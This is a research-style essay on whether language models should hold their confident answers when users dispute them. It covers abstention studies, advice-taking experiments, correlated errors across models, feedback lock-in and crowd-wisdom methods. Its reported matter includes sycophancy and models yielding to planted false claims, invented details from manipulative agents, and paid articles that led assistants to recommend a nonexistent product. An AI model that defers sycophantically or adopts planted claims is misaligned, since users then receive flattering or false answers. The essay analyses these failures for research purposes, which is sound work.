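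Zhang, Huang and colleagues also tested whether support on the web can identify false answers. They took 200 answers from GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, searched for each claim, and scored how well the top three results supported it, giving more weight to reputable sites. Another model marked 41 of the answers as false. The support score had an AUROC of 0.47, about chance. For 50 questions about recent events it was 0.28, but only three of those answers were false, so this figure is very uncertain. In one case, about Indonesia moving its capital, the search found plenty of support for competing answers that were correct at different times.

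Most of the 200 questions came from TruthfulQA, which Lin and colleagues designed around popular misconceptions, so frequency was bound to be a poor guide to truth. The score also relied on matching capitalised words in search results, which is a crude measure of support. The result is evidence that web support fails on hard cases, but it doesn't show how well it works on ordinary questions.

Namesakes cause a different problem, because a frequent claim may be true of someone else. Most text about "Michael Jordan" concerns the basketball player, so a question about the machine-learning researcher of the same name could get an answer that is true of the player instead. There is less direct evidence for this problem, but Min and colleagues' study included false sentences that gave the wrong relation between two names, and these show that high frequency can mislead in a similar way.

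Frequency is a weak guide to truth about local matters because writers choose subjects that interest readers. Reber and Unkelbach describe a 1978 study in which participants compared causes of death. Stomach cancer killed about five times as many people as homicide, but the news covered homicide far more, which distorted people's estimates. Small places get little coverage. If a village library changes its opening hours, a resident may know the new ones while every page online still gives the old ones, most of them copied from a single directory.

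A model would assign the resident's answer a low probability, but rarity alone is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. Reber and Unkelbach similarly argue that fluency can be a good reason to believe familiar statements, but that a lack of fluency is not a reason to disbelieve new ones.

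## Do models hold more firmly to familiar answers when challenged?

Whether a model accepts a correction depends partly on how much its confidence affects its behavior. Experiments show that models use confidence to decide whether to answer, and that they give up uncertain answers more readily than certain ones. None of these experiments tests whether a model defends a familiar answer more firmly than an obscure one that is just as likely to be right.

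### Deciding whether to answer

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, had four models answer 1,000 hard factual questions with four options each. They measured each model's confidence from the token probabilities of the options, rescaled to match its accuracy on other questions. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one.

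GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. A ten-point rise in its earlier confidence lowered its chance of declining by about 12 points, and it was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%. The researchers also scored how well retrieved text matched each question, which is the study's closest measure of familiarity. This score had about a tenth as large an effect as confidence, though familiarity could still matter by raising confidence.

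To test causation, the researchers changed the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B. They picked 50 questions that the model answered correctly, 25 where it strongly preferred its answer to declining and 25 where the preference was weak. They then subtracted the average activations for the weak group from those for the strong group. Adding this difference while the model processed 500 new questions should make it act more confidently, and subtracting it should make it act less confidently. Gemma declined 28.2% of the questions with no change, 7.0% with the largest addition and 66.5% with the largest subtraction.

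Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67.1% of this effect came from confidence moving between the "decline" option and the real answers, and 26.2% from a change in how the model turns a given level of confidence into a decision. The larger figure is less informative than it looks, because a model that picks its most probable option declines exactly when that option is "decline", so a shift in confidence between the options is almost the same as the change in behaviour. The activations may also partly represent reluctance to answer. Still, the experiment is good evidence that something closely tied to confidence controls whether the model answers.

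In a final test, the researchers told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which is close to a probability-based rule. GPT-4o followed the instruction only roughly. At a confidence of *C* per cent, it was equally likely to answer or decline when the threshold *T* was about

$$T = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

At 80% confidence this gives a threshold of about 46%, so GPT-4o declined half the time when its confidence was far above the level it was told to use. Gemma rarely declined under the same instruction, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well. Developers could not rely on an instruction alone to enforce the rule.

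Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models even after accounting for token probability, although it was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. This fits Kumaran's finding that stated confidence tracks a model's commitment to an answer more than its correctness.

### Changing an answer after advice

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested how a model responds to another model's answer. Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. A second prompt then described an invented model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The prompt said that this model had given the same answer as Gemma or the opposite one, or it did not reveal the answer. It also either displayed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with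 "xx", so that Gemma had no record of its choice.

Gemma switched after opposing advice 85.0% of the time when it could not see its first answer, but only 39.2% of the time when it could. In a simpler task, picking the even number out of two, it usually changed a wrong answer that the researchers had planted as its own, so it was not just copying the answer it saw. The preference for the visible answer disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to a different model. This resembles models' preference for their own text, but Gemma could not have recognised its answer by style, because the answer was only "a" or "b".

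Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. If a model's confidence in its answer is *p* and an adviser with accuracy *a* gives the other answer, Bayes' rule sets the new confidence at

$$p' = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}$$

This is below one half only if *p* is less than *a*, so an ideal observer switches only when the adviser is more likely to be right than it is. Gemma switched at much higher levels of confidence when its first answer was hidden:

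| Adviser's stated accuracy | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence below which an ideal observer switches | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time | 77% | 92% | 96% |

At confidence levels of up to 77%, Gemma usually deferred to an adviser who was right 50% of the time on two-option questions, which is no better than a coin toss.

A model can be both stubborn and oversensitive because the two push its confidence in opposite directions. Suppose Gemma is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. Gemma's confidence should fall by 17 points, to 63%. When its answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have. Here that would take it to about 37%, so Gemma would switch answers. When its answer was visible, its confidence fell about twice as far as it should have, which would take it to 46%.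 But seeing its own answer also raised its confidence by about 21 points, which would bring it back to 67%, so Gemma would keep its answer.

The two errors partly cancelled out in the experiment as well. When Gemma received opposing advice but couldn't see its first answer, its confidence in that answer was too low by 0.30 on average. When it could see its answer and the adviser gave no information, its confidence was too high by 0.21. When it saw both its answer and opposing advice, as in an ordinary conversation, its confidence was too high by only 0.09. A model can therefore seem reasonably balanced in a dispute even if it weighs the evidence poorly.

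GPT-4o showed the same two tendencies. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback may make models too deferential, but they doubt this is the whole explanation. If it were, models should also overreact to supporting advice, and Gemma's response to supporting advice was nearly ideal. In addition, the opposing advice came from another model, not a user.

### Familiar and unfamiliar context

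*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* is the study that comes closest to varying familiarity. It introduces a test called P-StaT. The researchers asked 21 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither. They then asked again with 100 other statements placed before the question. Some of these came from fiction, such as one that puts Bikini Bottom, SpongeBob's home, in the Pacific Ocean, and others used invented names, such as one that puts Norminsk in Jamoates.

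The retraction rate is the share of true statements that a model first accepted and then called false or neither. The median rates were:

| Statements placed before the question | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with names that resemble real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with names that resemble fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| From fiction | 27% | 34% |
| From fiction, and true within the story | 17% | 29% |

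Invented statements unsettled models' true beliefs more than fictional statements did, although the difference was less clear for statements about medicines. The experiment varied the familiarity of the surrounding text, not of the belief under challenge. No user argued with the model, and the invented statements did not contradict the true ones. After reading 100 sentences about places that do not exist, a model might assume the next question was also about an invented place and so choose "neither".

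In an exploratory analysis, the researchers grouped the retracted statements and had another language model suggest what each group had in common. Rare or obscure concepts, such as ptomaine and nard, were a theme for 15 of the 21 models. This fits the idea that models hold unfamiliar beliefs less firmly, but the researchers did not count how often these concepts occur in training text. Ambiguous names and technical terms were also common themes, so the statements may have been hard for other reasons.

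### When a document contradicts the model

Researchers have more often studied conflicts between a model's own answer and a document in its prompt. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about topics such as drug doses and Olympic records, then supplied a document in which they had sometimes altered the answer. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3% of the time.

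Models adopted the document's answer less often when their own answer had a higher average token probability. Depending on the model and subject, a ten-point rise in probability lowered the adoption rate by 1 to 4.5 points, so even a rise from 0 to 100% would lower it by only 10 to 45 points. The document's content also mattered. In one case, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of a drug as 20 mg, when the correct figure was 30 mg. It adopted the document's answer when that was 45 mg but kept its own when the document gave 300 mg.

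Wu and colleagues also tested something close to the probability-based rule. They kept a model's original answer whenever its token probability ranked higher, among the model's answers without documents, than the new answer's did among answers with documents. The results for GPT-4o, with equal weight on cases where only the model was right and cases where only the document was, were:

| | Without the rule | With the rule |
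|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 61.5% | 75.4% |
| Wrongly adopted the document's answer | 30.4% | 10.7% |
| Wrongly kept its own answer | 2.1% | 8.5% |

The rule helped because half of these documents were wrong. By these figures, it prevents about 39 errors per 100 cases where the model is right and causes about 13 per 100 where the document is right. It would therefore do more harm than good if documents were right in more than about three quarters of conflicts. The models are also old, and GPT-4 relied less on documents when prompted to use its own judgement, so the results depend partly on the prompt.

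Later work suggests that a model's confidence after a challenge may be a weak indicator of error. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o false evidence, such as a passage claiming that animal cells get their energy from chloroplasts. On trivia questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 70.2%, but its average stated confidence fell only from 0.83 to 0.80. Across the tests, only GPT-4o's stated confidence fell significantly. Kim and colleagues did not examine whether answers with a lower initial probability were easier to overturn.

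### Confidence or deference

When a user pushes back, a model may yield because it is unsure or because its training has made it agreeable. Researchers call excessive agreement with users sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that the rate at which a model changes its answers mixes two things, how firmly it held them and how strongly the user's claim influences it. In terms of log-odds, if *m* is the model's initial lead for its own answer over the user's, and *s* is the shift that the challenge produces, the model switches when

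$$s > m$$

If a challenge shifts the log-odds by 2 toward the other answer, the model drops an answer it gave 73% probability (log-odds of 1) but keeps one it gave 95% (log-odds of 3). Two models can therefore be equally open to influence and still change their answers at very different rates.

There is good evidence that models hold more firmly to answers they are initially confident in. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) compares how often models switch answers when fully certain, which it treats as pure sycophancy, with how often they switch when less certain. Average switch rates were 10.6 to 27.5 percentage points higher when models were less certain, depending on the set of questions. The increase was about 16 points for GPT-5.4 on business and economics questions, and 70.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B on economics questions.

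Models also switch answers when they are certain, so uncertainty does not fully explain switching. Even a challenge that contains no information can change their answers. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), the question "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of answers, and an explicit false claim changed between 15% and 34%.

Not all of this is deference to the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often move towards an asserted answer whether or not the prompt presents it as the user's belief. *Not One Belief* separates a user's disagreement from the answer the user proposes, and finds that for short facts the proposed answer accounts for almost all of the effect. So proposing "Antonio Meucci" may sway a model more than telling it that its answer is wrong. Gemma's overreaction to another model's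 advice also suggests a general sensitivity to contradiction.

Confidence explains a good deal about which answers a model gives up. Much of the remaining influence on short factual answers seems to come from a readiness to accept whatever the prompt asserts, and there is weaker evidence for deference to users in particular. These studies do not establish what percentage of yielding each cause accounts for. It is also unclear how far training on human approval is responsible, because, as *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* notes, different studies trace sycophancy to pretraining, instruction tuning and preference training.

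Familiarity could make models hold answers more firmly by raising their confidence, but the closest evidence on disputes compares topics rather than familiar and unfamiliar answers. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports average sycophancy rates of 0.24 to 0.26 for questions about people, the arts and sports, compared with 0.13 for history and 0.15 for geography. The same tendency appeared among questions of similar difficulty. Models also accepted users' corrections more often on people, the arts and sports, which would fit with holding those answers less firmly. But topic is a poor measure of familiarity, since sports questions can be about famous or obscure players.

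The missing experiment would compare familiar and obscure answers on which a model is equally accurate, and challenge both in the same way. Researchers could use a model with public training data and count the documents that link each question's subject to the model's answer. They would choose questions so that the model was right, say, 70% of the time at both high and low counts. The user's alternative would also have to be equally familiar in both groups, because P-StaT suggests that the familiarity of the opposing text may matter. With *C* for confidence before the challenge and *F* for the familiarity of the model's answer, a regression could then separate their effects:

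$$\log \frac{P(\text{keep})}{P(\text{switch})} = \alpha + \beta C + \gamma F$$

If the model kept familiar answers more often when challenged but *γ* was close to zero, its higher confidence in those answers would explain the difference. If *γ* was clearly positive, the model would be keeping familiar answers more often than its confidence in them could explain.

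## Would standing by probable answers defend truth or entrench majority error?

Models are already less likely to change answers they are confident in, and the probability-based rule would turn this tendency into a fixed policy. If most disputed answers are true, the rule would preserve many more true answers than false ones. But it would also preserve every popular error the model has learned, however good the evidence against it. Several changes to the rule could reduce this problem, though each has a serious weakness.

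### The rule and a worked case

Let *C*(*a*) be the model's confidence in its answer *a*, measured before anyone objects and always with the same prompt. A user then proposes a different answer, *b*. With a threshold *τ*, the probability-based rule is:

$$\text{final answer} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } C(a) \ge \tau \\ b & \text{if } C(a) < \tau \end{cases}$$

The rule ignores who objects, how often and for what reasons.

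Suppose that 1,000 users each dispute an answer to which the model gives a probability of 0.9. The model's answer is true in 900 cases. In the other 100 it is a popular misconception, and the user's alternative is right. The model is perfectly calibrated on these answers, but its confidence is the same in both groups, so no confidence threshold can separate them. If the model stands by every answer with a probability of at least 0.9, it keeps all 1,000 and is right 900 times, but it is wrong in all 100 cases where the user is right. Raising the threshold above 0.9 makes it adopt the user's alternative every time, so it is right only 100 times.

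With this information, the model still does best by always standing by its answer. If it gave in to a random fifth of the users, it would correct 20 misconceptions and lose 180 true answers. Giving in would make sense only if keeping a misconception did more than nine times as much harm as losing a true answer.

Whether standing by probable answers defends truth or entrenches error depends on which answers users dispute. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers at a probability of 0.9, and 9,000 of them are true. If users dispute one answer in ten, regardless of whether it is true, the model is right in 90% of disputes. But few people dispute a popular myth unless they have heard that it is false. If users dispute 40% of the 1,000 false answers and 5% of the true ones, the model is right in only 450 of 850 disputes, or 53%. In line with Elga's account of disagreement, a developer should therefore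 use only disputed answers to set the threshold for standing by an answer.

### What the rule protects

Without a rule for standing by probable answers, models often give up correct ones. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after a conversation in which other AI agents argued for a wrong option. GPT-5 abandoned 27% of the answers it had got right alone, Claude 4 Sonnet 15% and Qwen3 235B 67%. These rates don't show how confident the models were in those answers, so it is unclear how many a confidence threshold would have saved.

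Persistent pressure makes the problem worse. If a bare objection changes a correct answer 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Under the rule, the model keeps an answer above the threshold through every attempt, because the rule uses the model's confidence from before the first objection. Neither a lone manipulator nor someone who sincerely believes that the Moon landing was a hoax can change such an answer by repeating an objection.

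The rule also keeps answers from depending on who insists. Two patients who ask about the same drug should get the same answer even if one argues and the other doesn't. A model that changes its answers under pressure might give the patient who argues a wrong answer about the dose.

A rule of standing by probable answers protects any claim the model assigns high probability, including a false one that a manipulator has planted in enough training documents.

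In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how hard it can be to remove a planted claim, although they studied agents' memories and search results rather than training. They built networks of AI agents that exchanged messages, kept private memories and published articles that the others could find. Some of the agents promoted one of 540 invented claims. In the worst case, 96% of the other agents accepted the claims. Acceptance barely fell after the promoters stopped, because their articles and the agents' memories remained.

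Refutations aimed at the particular claim worked better than general precautions. The best intervention cut acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8%. If a planted claim had become probable enough to a model, the rule of standing by probable answers would make the model ignore these refutations too.

### What the rule entrenches

Standing by probable answers most clearly entrenches error when the correct answer has recently changed. Suppose a medical body changes a recommended dose, and the next day a doctor who has read the new guideline disputes the model's answer. The model is as confident in the old dose as it was before the change, because its parameters are the same. Vladika and colleagues found that models rely on outdated medical knowledge, which suggests that such disputes will be common.

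An expert who disagrees with most colleagues has a similar problem, since the colleagues wrote most of the training text. Many such dissenters are wrong, and a model following the rule would correctly resist them. But it would resist a scientist with a decisive new experiment just as much as one with a bad theory.

People with local knowledge are outnumbered in writing even when nobody nearby disagrees with them. A Quechua speaker may correct a model about a festival in her own village when most of the text about it comes from travel writers who copied one another in Spanish or English. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) provides some evidence that models share errors about local matters. When models got a question about Colombian law wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These errors, which the paper calls shared misconceptions, might come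 from the law of countries that appear more often in text, but that is conjecture.

Such errors harm the same people repeatedly. Suppose that 100 people make the 1,000 challenges in the worked case, ten each. If the misconceptions were spread at random, each person would wrongly lose about one dispute. But if all 100 misconceptions concern the history of one region, and ten people from that region challenge them, those ten people wrongly lose every dispute and nobody else wrongly loses any. The model is right 90% of the time in both cases, so its average accuracy would not reveal the difference. The ten people cannot do better by trying again, because the model's confidence in each answer will be the same.

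### Asking a second model

Someone who loses a dispute with one model can ask another, and a developer might do the same before overruling a user. How much the second model's agreement adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose the first model gives 900 true answers and 100 misconceptions, and the second agrees with 810 of the true answers. If the second model's errors are independent, it might repeat only 10 of the misconceptions, so 810 of the 820 shared answers would be right, or 98.8%. If it has learned the same myths and repeats 80 of the misconceptions, the figure is 810 out of 890, or 91%, which is one point higher than the first model's accuracy alone.

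Evidence suggests that models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two related Llama models did so 97% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same developer agreed on errors more often, as did more accurate models.

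Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much independent information a group of models provides. The models chose the better of two responses, and the researchers measured how strongly their errors correlated. For *n* models with an average error correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent models that would provide the same information is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

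Ten judges built from open models had errors with a correlation of about 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges, although they come from different companies.

Frontier models and weaker open models shared far fewer errors, with a correlation of 0.07. Adding weaker models therefore increased independent information, but they also made more mistakes. A majority vote of the three strong models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for a mixed group of eleven. These tests involve judging responses, so the exact figures may not apply to factual disputes. The formula also describes how much averaging reduces random variation, not the probability that a unanimous answer is right.

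Majority voting had a similar problem on Colombian law. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%. Shared errors are one reason, though giving weak models an equal vote would also lower the majority's accuracy.

Agreement is much better evidence when wrong answers vary. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) had several models solve each problem independently and used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions by Qwen3 235B. This method picked the right solution on 56.7% of 30 competition mathematics problems, the highest rate possible with those solutions. The most common answer among repeated attempts by one model was right on 36.7%. On graduate-level science questions, the advantage was only 2.6 percentage points and could have been due to chance.

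Liu gives a formula for the probability that all *M* models agree on the same wrong answer:

$$\text{floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

Here *a* is the models' average accuracy and *s* is the probability that a model that errs chooses the most tempting wrong answer. If four models are each right 90% of the time (*a* = 0.9) and every error repeats the same popular myth (*s* = 1), all four give the myth on 0.01% of questions when their errors are independent, on 0.5% when the correlation is 0.2, and on 3.7% when it is 0.56. In Liu's tests, the rate of unanimous error was zero on the competition problems, 3.0% on the science questions and 14.3% on a broad set of multiple-choice questions. A second model's opinion is therefore more useful on a calculation than on a claim that many people get wrong.

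### Whether errors feed back into training

If models' answers end up in the text that trains later models, defending a popular error could make it more popular. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that such feedback can lock a whole population into a false belief. In their mathematical model, users each make noisy measurements of some quantity and share their beliefs with a language model, which combines them and reports the result back. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it partly reflects their own beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice.

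What happens next depends on *λ*₁, how much the language model trusts each user, and *λ*₂, how much each user trusts the language model. Each time a belief travels from the users to the language model and back, its weight changes by a factor of

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this factor is below 1, the group reaches the truth. If it is above 1, early errors gain weight faster than new measurements can correct them, and the group becomes confident in a false value. With 100 users and both trust levels at 0.1, the factor is exactly 1. Raising both levels to 0.11 increases it to 1.21, and a belief's weight then grows about 14,000-fold over 50 round trips.

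A model that follows the probability-based rule and ignores its users has a *λ*₁ of zero, which breaks the feedback loop. But the rule applies only within conversations, so the feedback returns if developers later train the model on those conversations, or on text that users wrote after believing its answers.

The mathematics shows that lock-in is possible, but not that it is happening. Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model repeatedly consulted another copy about four political and social topics. The copies converged on views near one extreme, but they had no new evidence, and identical models may converge more easily than people.

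The researchers then measured the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages, using 837,989 real conversations with ChatGPT models over about a year. Diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downwards at each of the three model updates they could examine. When they followed individual heavy users, all six versions of the analysis gave results in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage. Because it concerns the range of ideas in users' messages, it doesn't show that users adopted false beliefs or that model output had returned to the training text.

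Yu and colleagues' agents could create a loop more directly, since those that accepted a false claim published articles supporting it. But acceptance stayed high even when these agents could not publish, so the claims could spread without the loop.

The evidence that models resemble one another is stronger. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured the surprisal of one-word answers from 105 models, comparing each model's answers with those of the others. For 91 of the models, average surprisal was at most 2.09 bits, equivalent to an answer that matches about 23% of the other models' answers. Microsoft's phi-4 was the clearest exception. In 32% of cases, it gave a word that no other model gave. Similar word choices don't imply shared false beliefs, but they suggest that large amounts of model output in training text would add many copies of the same few answers.

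### Counting the crowd twice

The users in Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model mistakenly count the same evidence twice. A language model can make this mistake in a dispute if its confidence comes from what most people say and the user already knows what most people say.

Suppose that the many texts crediting Bell with the telephone make him nine times as likely as Meucci to have invented it. The model has learned from these texts and gives Bell a 90% probability. The user has read them too, but has also found a document that is 20 times as likely to exist if Meucci invented the telephone. The user's odds are therefore 20 to 9 in favour of Meucci, a probability of 69%.

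If the model treated the user's opinion as independent of its own, it would count the common texts twice, once through its own odds and once through the user's. It would multiply its odds for Bell, 9, by the user's odds for Bell, 9/20, and get about 4, or 80% for Bell. Counting those texts once leaves Meucci ahead at 69%. The crowd's view is legitimate evidence against a dissenter, but the model shouldn't count it again when the dissenter has already allowed for it.

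Double counting can also mislead a group of experts. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked art professionals to estimate the prices of twentieth-century artworks. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of correctly pricing it above $30,000, but the chance that a majority would do so was only 10%. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare, and the vote counted this shared knowledge once for each of them.

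In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett (2019) offers a test for when agreement adds evidence. If someone could have predicted with certainty that two people, or twenty, would reach the same conclusion, their shared belief provides only as much evidence as one person's. By this test, a second model that learned from the same text adds little evidence when it also outputs "Bell". Rasmus Jaksland uses jury theorems, which relate a group's accuracy to that of its members, to argue that a majority can still be evidence when its members depend on one another only moderately. Both can be right, but the dependence behind a popular myth may be more than moderate.

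In practice, the conversation rarely shows what the user has taken into account. Someone who has just read the model's answer knows the usual view, but may still disagree because they have extra evidence or because they are stubborn. Users can also claim to have weighed the usual view carefully when they haven't. The rule avoids this problem by giving the user's evidence no weight, which guards against bluffs but is a mistake when the document is real.

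### Discounting popular answers

One way to amend the rule is to lower the model's confidence when an answer is popular. If *F* is the number of documents that support the answer and *γ* sets the strength of the discount, the adjusted confidence *C*′ could follow

$$\log\frac{C'}{1-C'} = \log\frac{C}{1-C} - \gamma \log F$$

With *γ* = 0.2, 90% confidence in an answer falls to 69% if 1,000 documents support the answer, but only to 85% if ten do. With a threshold of 80%, the model would keep the obscure answer and give up the popular one.

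The strongest objection to the discount is that most popular answers are popular because they are true. The discount lowers confidence in Paris as the capital of France at least as much as it lowers confidence in a myth about the Great Wall. If the 900 true answers in the worked case are as popular as the 100 misconceptions, confidence in all 1,000 falls together, and the threshold still can't separate the true answers from the misconceptions.

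The discount could even worsen discrimination. Ni and colleagues found that, among answers with similar confidence, those mentioned more often with the question's subject were more likely to be right, so their popularity-based correction raises confidence in such answers. A developer could apply the discount only to topics where popular answers are usually wrong, but would first have to identify those topics.

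### Looking for surprisingly popular answers

Prelec and colleagues proposed the "surprisingly popular" method, in which people give their own answer and estimate the share of others who will agree. The method selects the answer with more support than people predicted.

For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes, because it is the state's best-known city. Most of them also expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect to be in the minority. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predict, so the method picks it.

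Prelec and colleagues also proved that no method can always find the right answer from votes and confidence alone. They constructed two questions with ideally rational voters. The first is about Philadelphia, and the second asks whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" votes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
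| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of "yes" votes | 81% | 42% |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

Only the predictions differ. The worked case has the same problem. In it, a true answer and a popular misconception have the same probability, so distinguishing them requires information other than probability.

In Prelec and colleagues' experiments, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote across 490 questions. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. Other evidence is mixed. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) found in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* that it predicted 51.4% of American football results correctly, compared with 53.9% for a majority vote. Among people who had done well on a football quiz, it was slightly better than the majority, at 60.2% to 59.0%. These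 gaps amount to only a few games. *SP-Rank* (2026), which introduces a large dataset for testing such methods, reports that the approach remains effective even when answers are sparse or noisy.

A developer could try this by asking several models for their answers and for how many others they expect to agree. If 40% said that the Great Wall is invisible from the Moon but the models had predicted that only 20% would, the method would favour "invisible". The method requires the models to predict one another's answers well, and they may not. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents estimated how many members of their group privately opposed a policy after a discussion in which most had gone along with it. The true figure was 80%, but the average estimates were 66% for GPT-4o mini, 49% for GPT-4o and 42% for Kimi-K2.7.

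*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the surprisingly popular method suits models less well than people. The researchers estimated each answer's expected support from how often models agree on other questions. In a simulation with four models that were right 60% to 90% of the time on two-option questions, majority voting was right 85.1% of the time and the surprisingly popular method 79.9%. They also proved that, on average, majority voting gives the right answer at least as large an advantage as the surprisingly popular method does.

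Their main proof and the simulation assume that the models err independently, which leaves out the shared misconceptions that the method is meant to correct. Ai and colleagues extend the theory to dependent models, and suggest that models have weaker systematic biases than people do. But in their own results, on exam questions where at least two of four models chose the same wrong option, a majority vote was right only 17.2% of the time. The best of their new methods, which gives more weight to models with higher estimated accuracy, reached 24.8%.

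The most serious objection applies to people as well as models. Suppose that 10% of people say the Moon landing was a hoax, while people on average expect only 6% to say so. The hoax answer is then surprisingly popular, so the method picks it even though 90% of people reject it. Prelec and colleagues' proof rules this out by assuming that people know how common each answer would be if it were true and if it were false, but people often underestimate how many others hold fringe beliefs. A rule based on this method could therefore lose the protection against fringe claims that made the original rule attractive.

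### Reconsidering only for specific reasons

A third option is for the model to keep its answer when a user merely insists, but reconsider when the user gives a specific reason it can check, such as a document, a calculation or the date of a new guideline. This would keep much of the protection against persistent users while letting the doctor with the new guideline correct the model. It also fits the double-counting argument, because a specific reason is most useful when it adds something the crowd's view doesn't include.

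The benefit of changing answers in response to reasons depends on how well the model judges those reasons. In the worked case, suppose that 60 of the 100 users who are right give a reason, and so do 90 of the 900 who are wrong. If the model accepted every reason, it would correct 60 misconceptions but lose 90 true answers. It would then be right 870 times, compared with 900 if it always kept its answer. If it judged 80% of the reasons correctly, it would correct 48 misconceptions and lose 18 true answers, so it would be right 930 times. It would need to judge more than 60% of the reasons correctly to do better than always keeping its answer.

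The main objection is that a manipulator can invent reasons, and models seem bad at resisting them. In another part of Xu and colleagues' experiment, the agents arguing for the wrong option had different roles. One added made-up details, another posed as an expert, and a third expressed doubt at first and then let the others convince it. Twelve of the 13 models had higher error rates than they did with a group without roles. Claude 4 Sonnet's error rate rose from 28.7% to 45.9%, and GPT-5's from 36.0% to 41.6%. The roles changed several things at once, so the invented details may not have caused the whole increase.

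Prompts and additional training reduced the group's influence by 74% on average, which suggests that models can learn to scrutinise reasons better. A model could also check a reason by searching for it, but a manipulator may have published the supporting pages. Yu and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation in which paid services published many promotional articles online for a nonexistent smart wristband, and several AI assistants later recommended it.

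The rule also favours people who can produce evidence in a form the model accepts. A doctor can cite the new guideline. The woman who corrects the model about her village's festival may have attended every year of her life, but if no written record supports her, the model can't distinguish her from someone who is only insisting.
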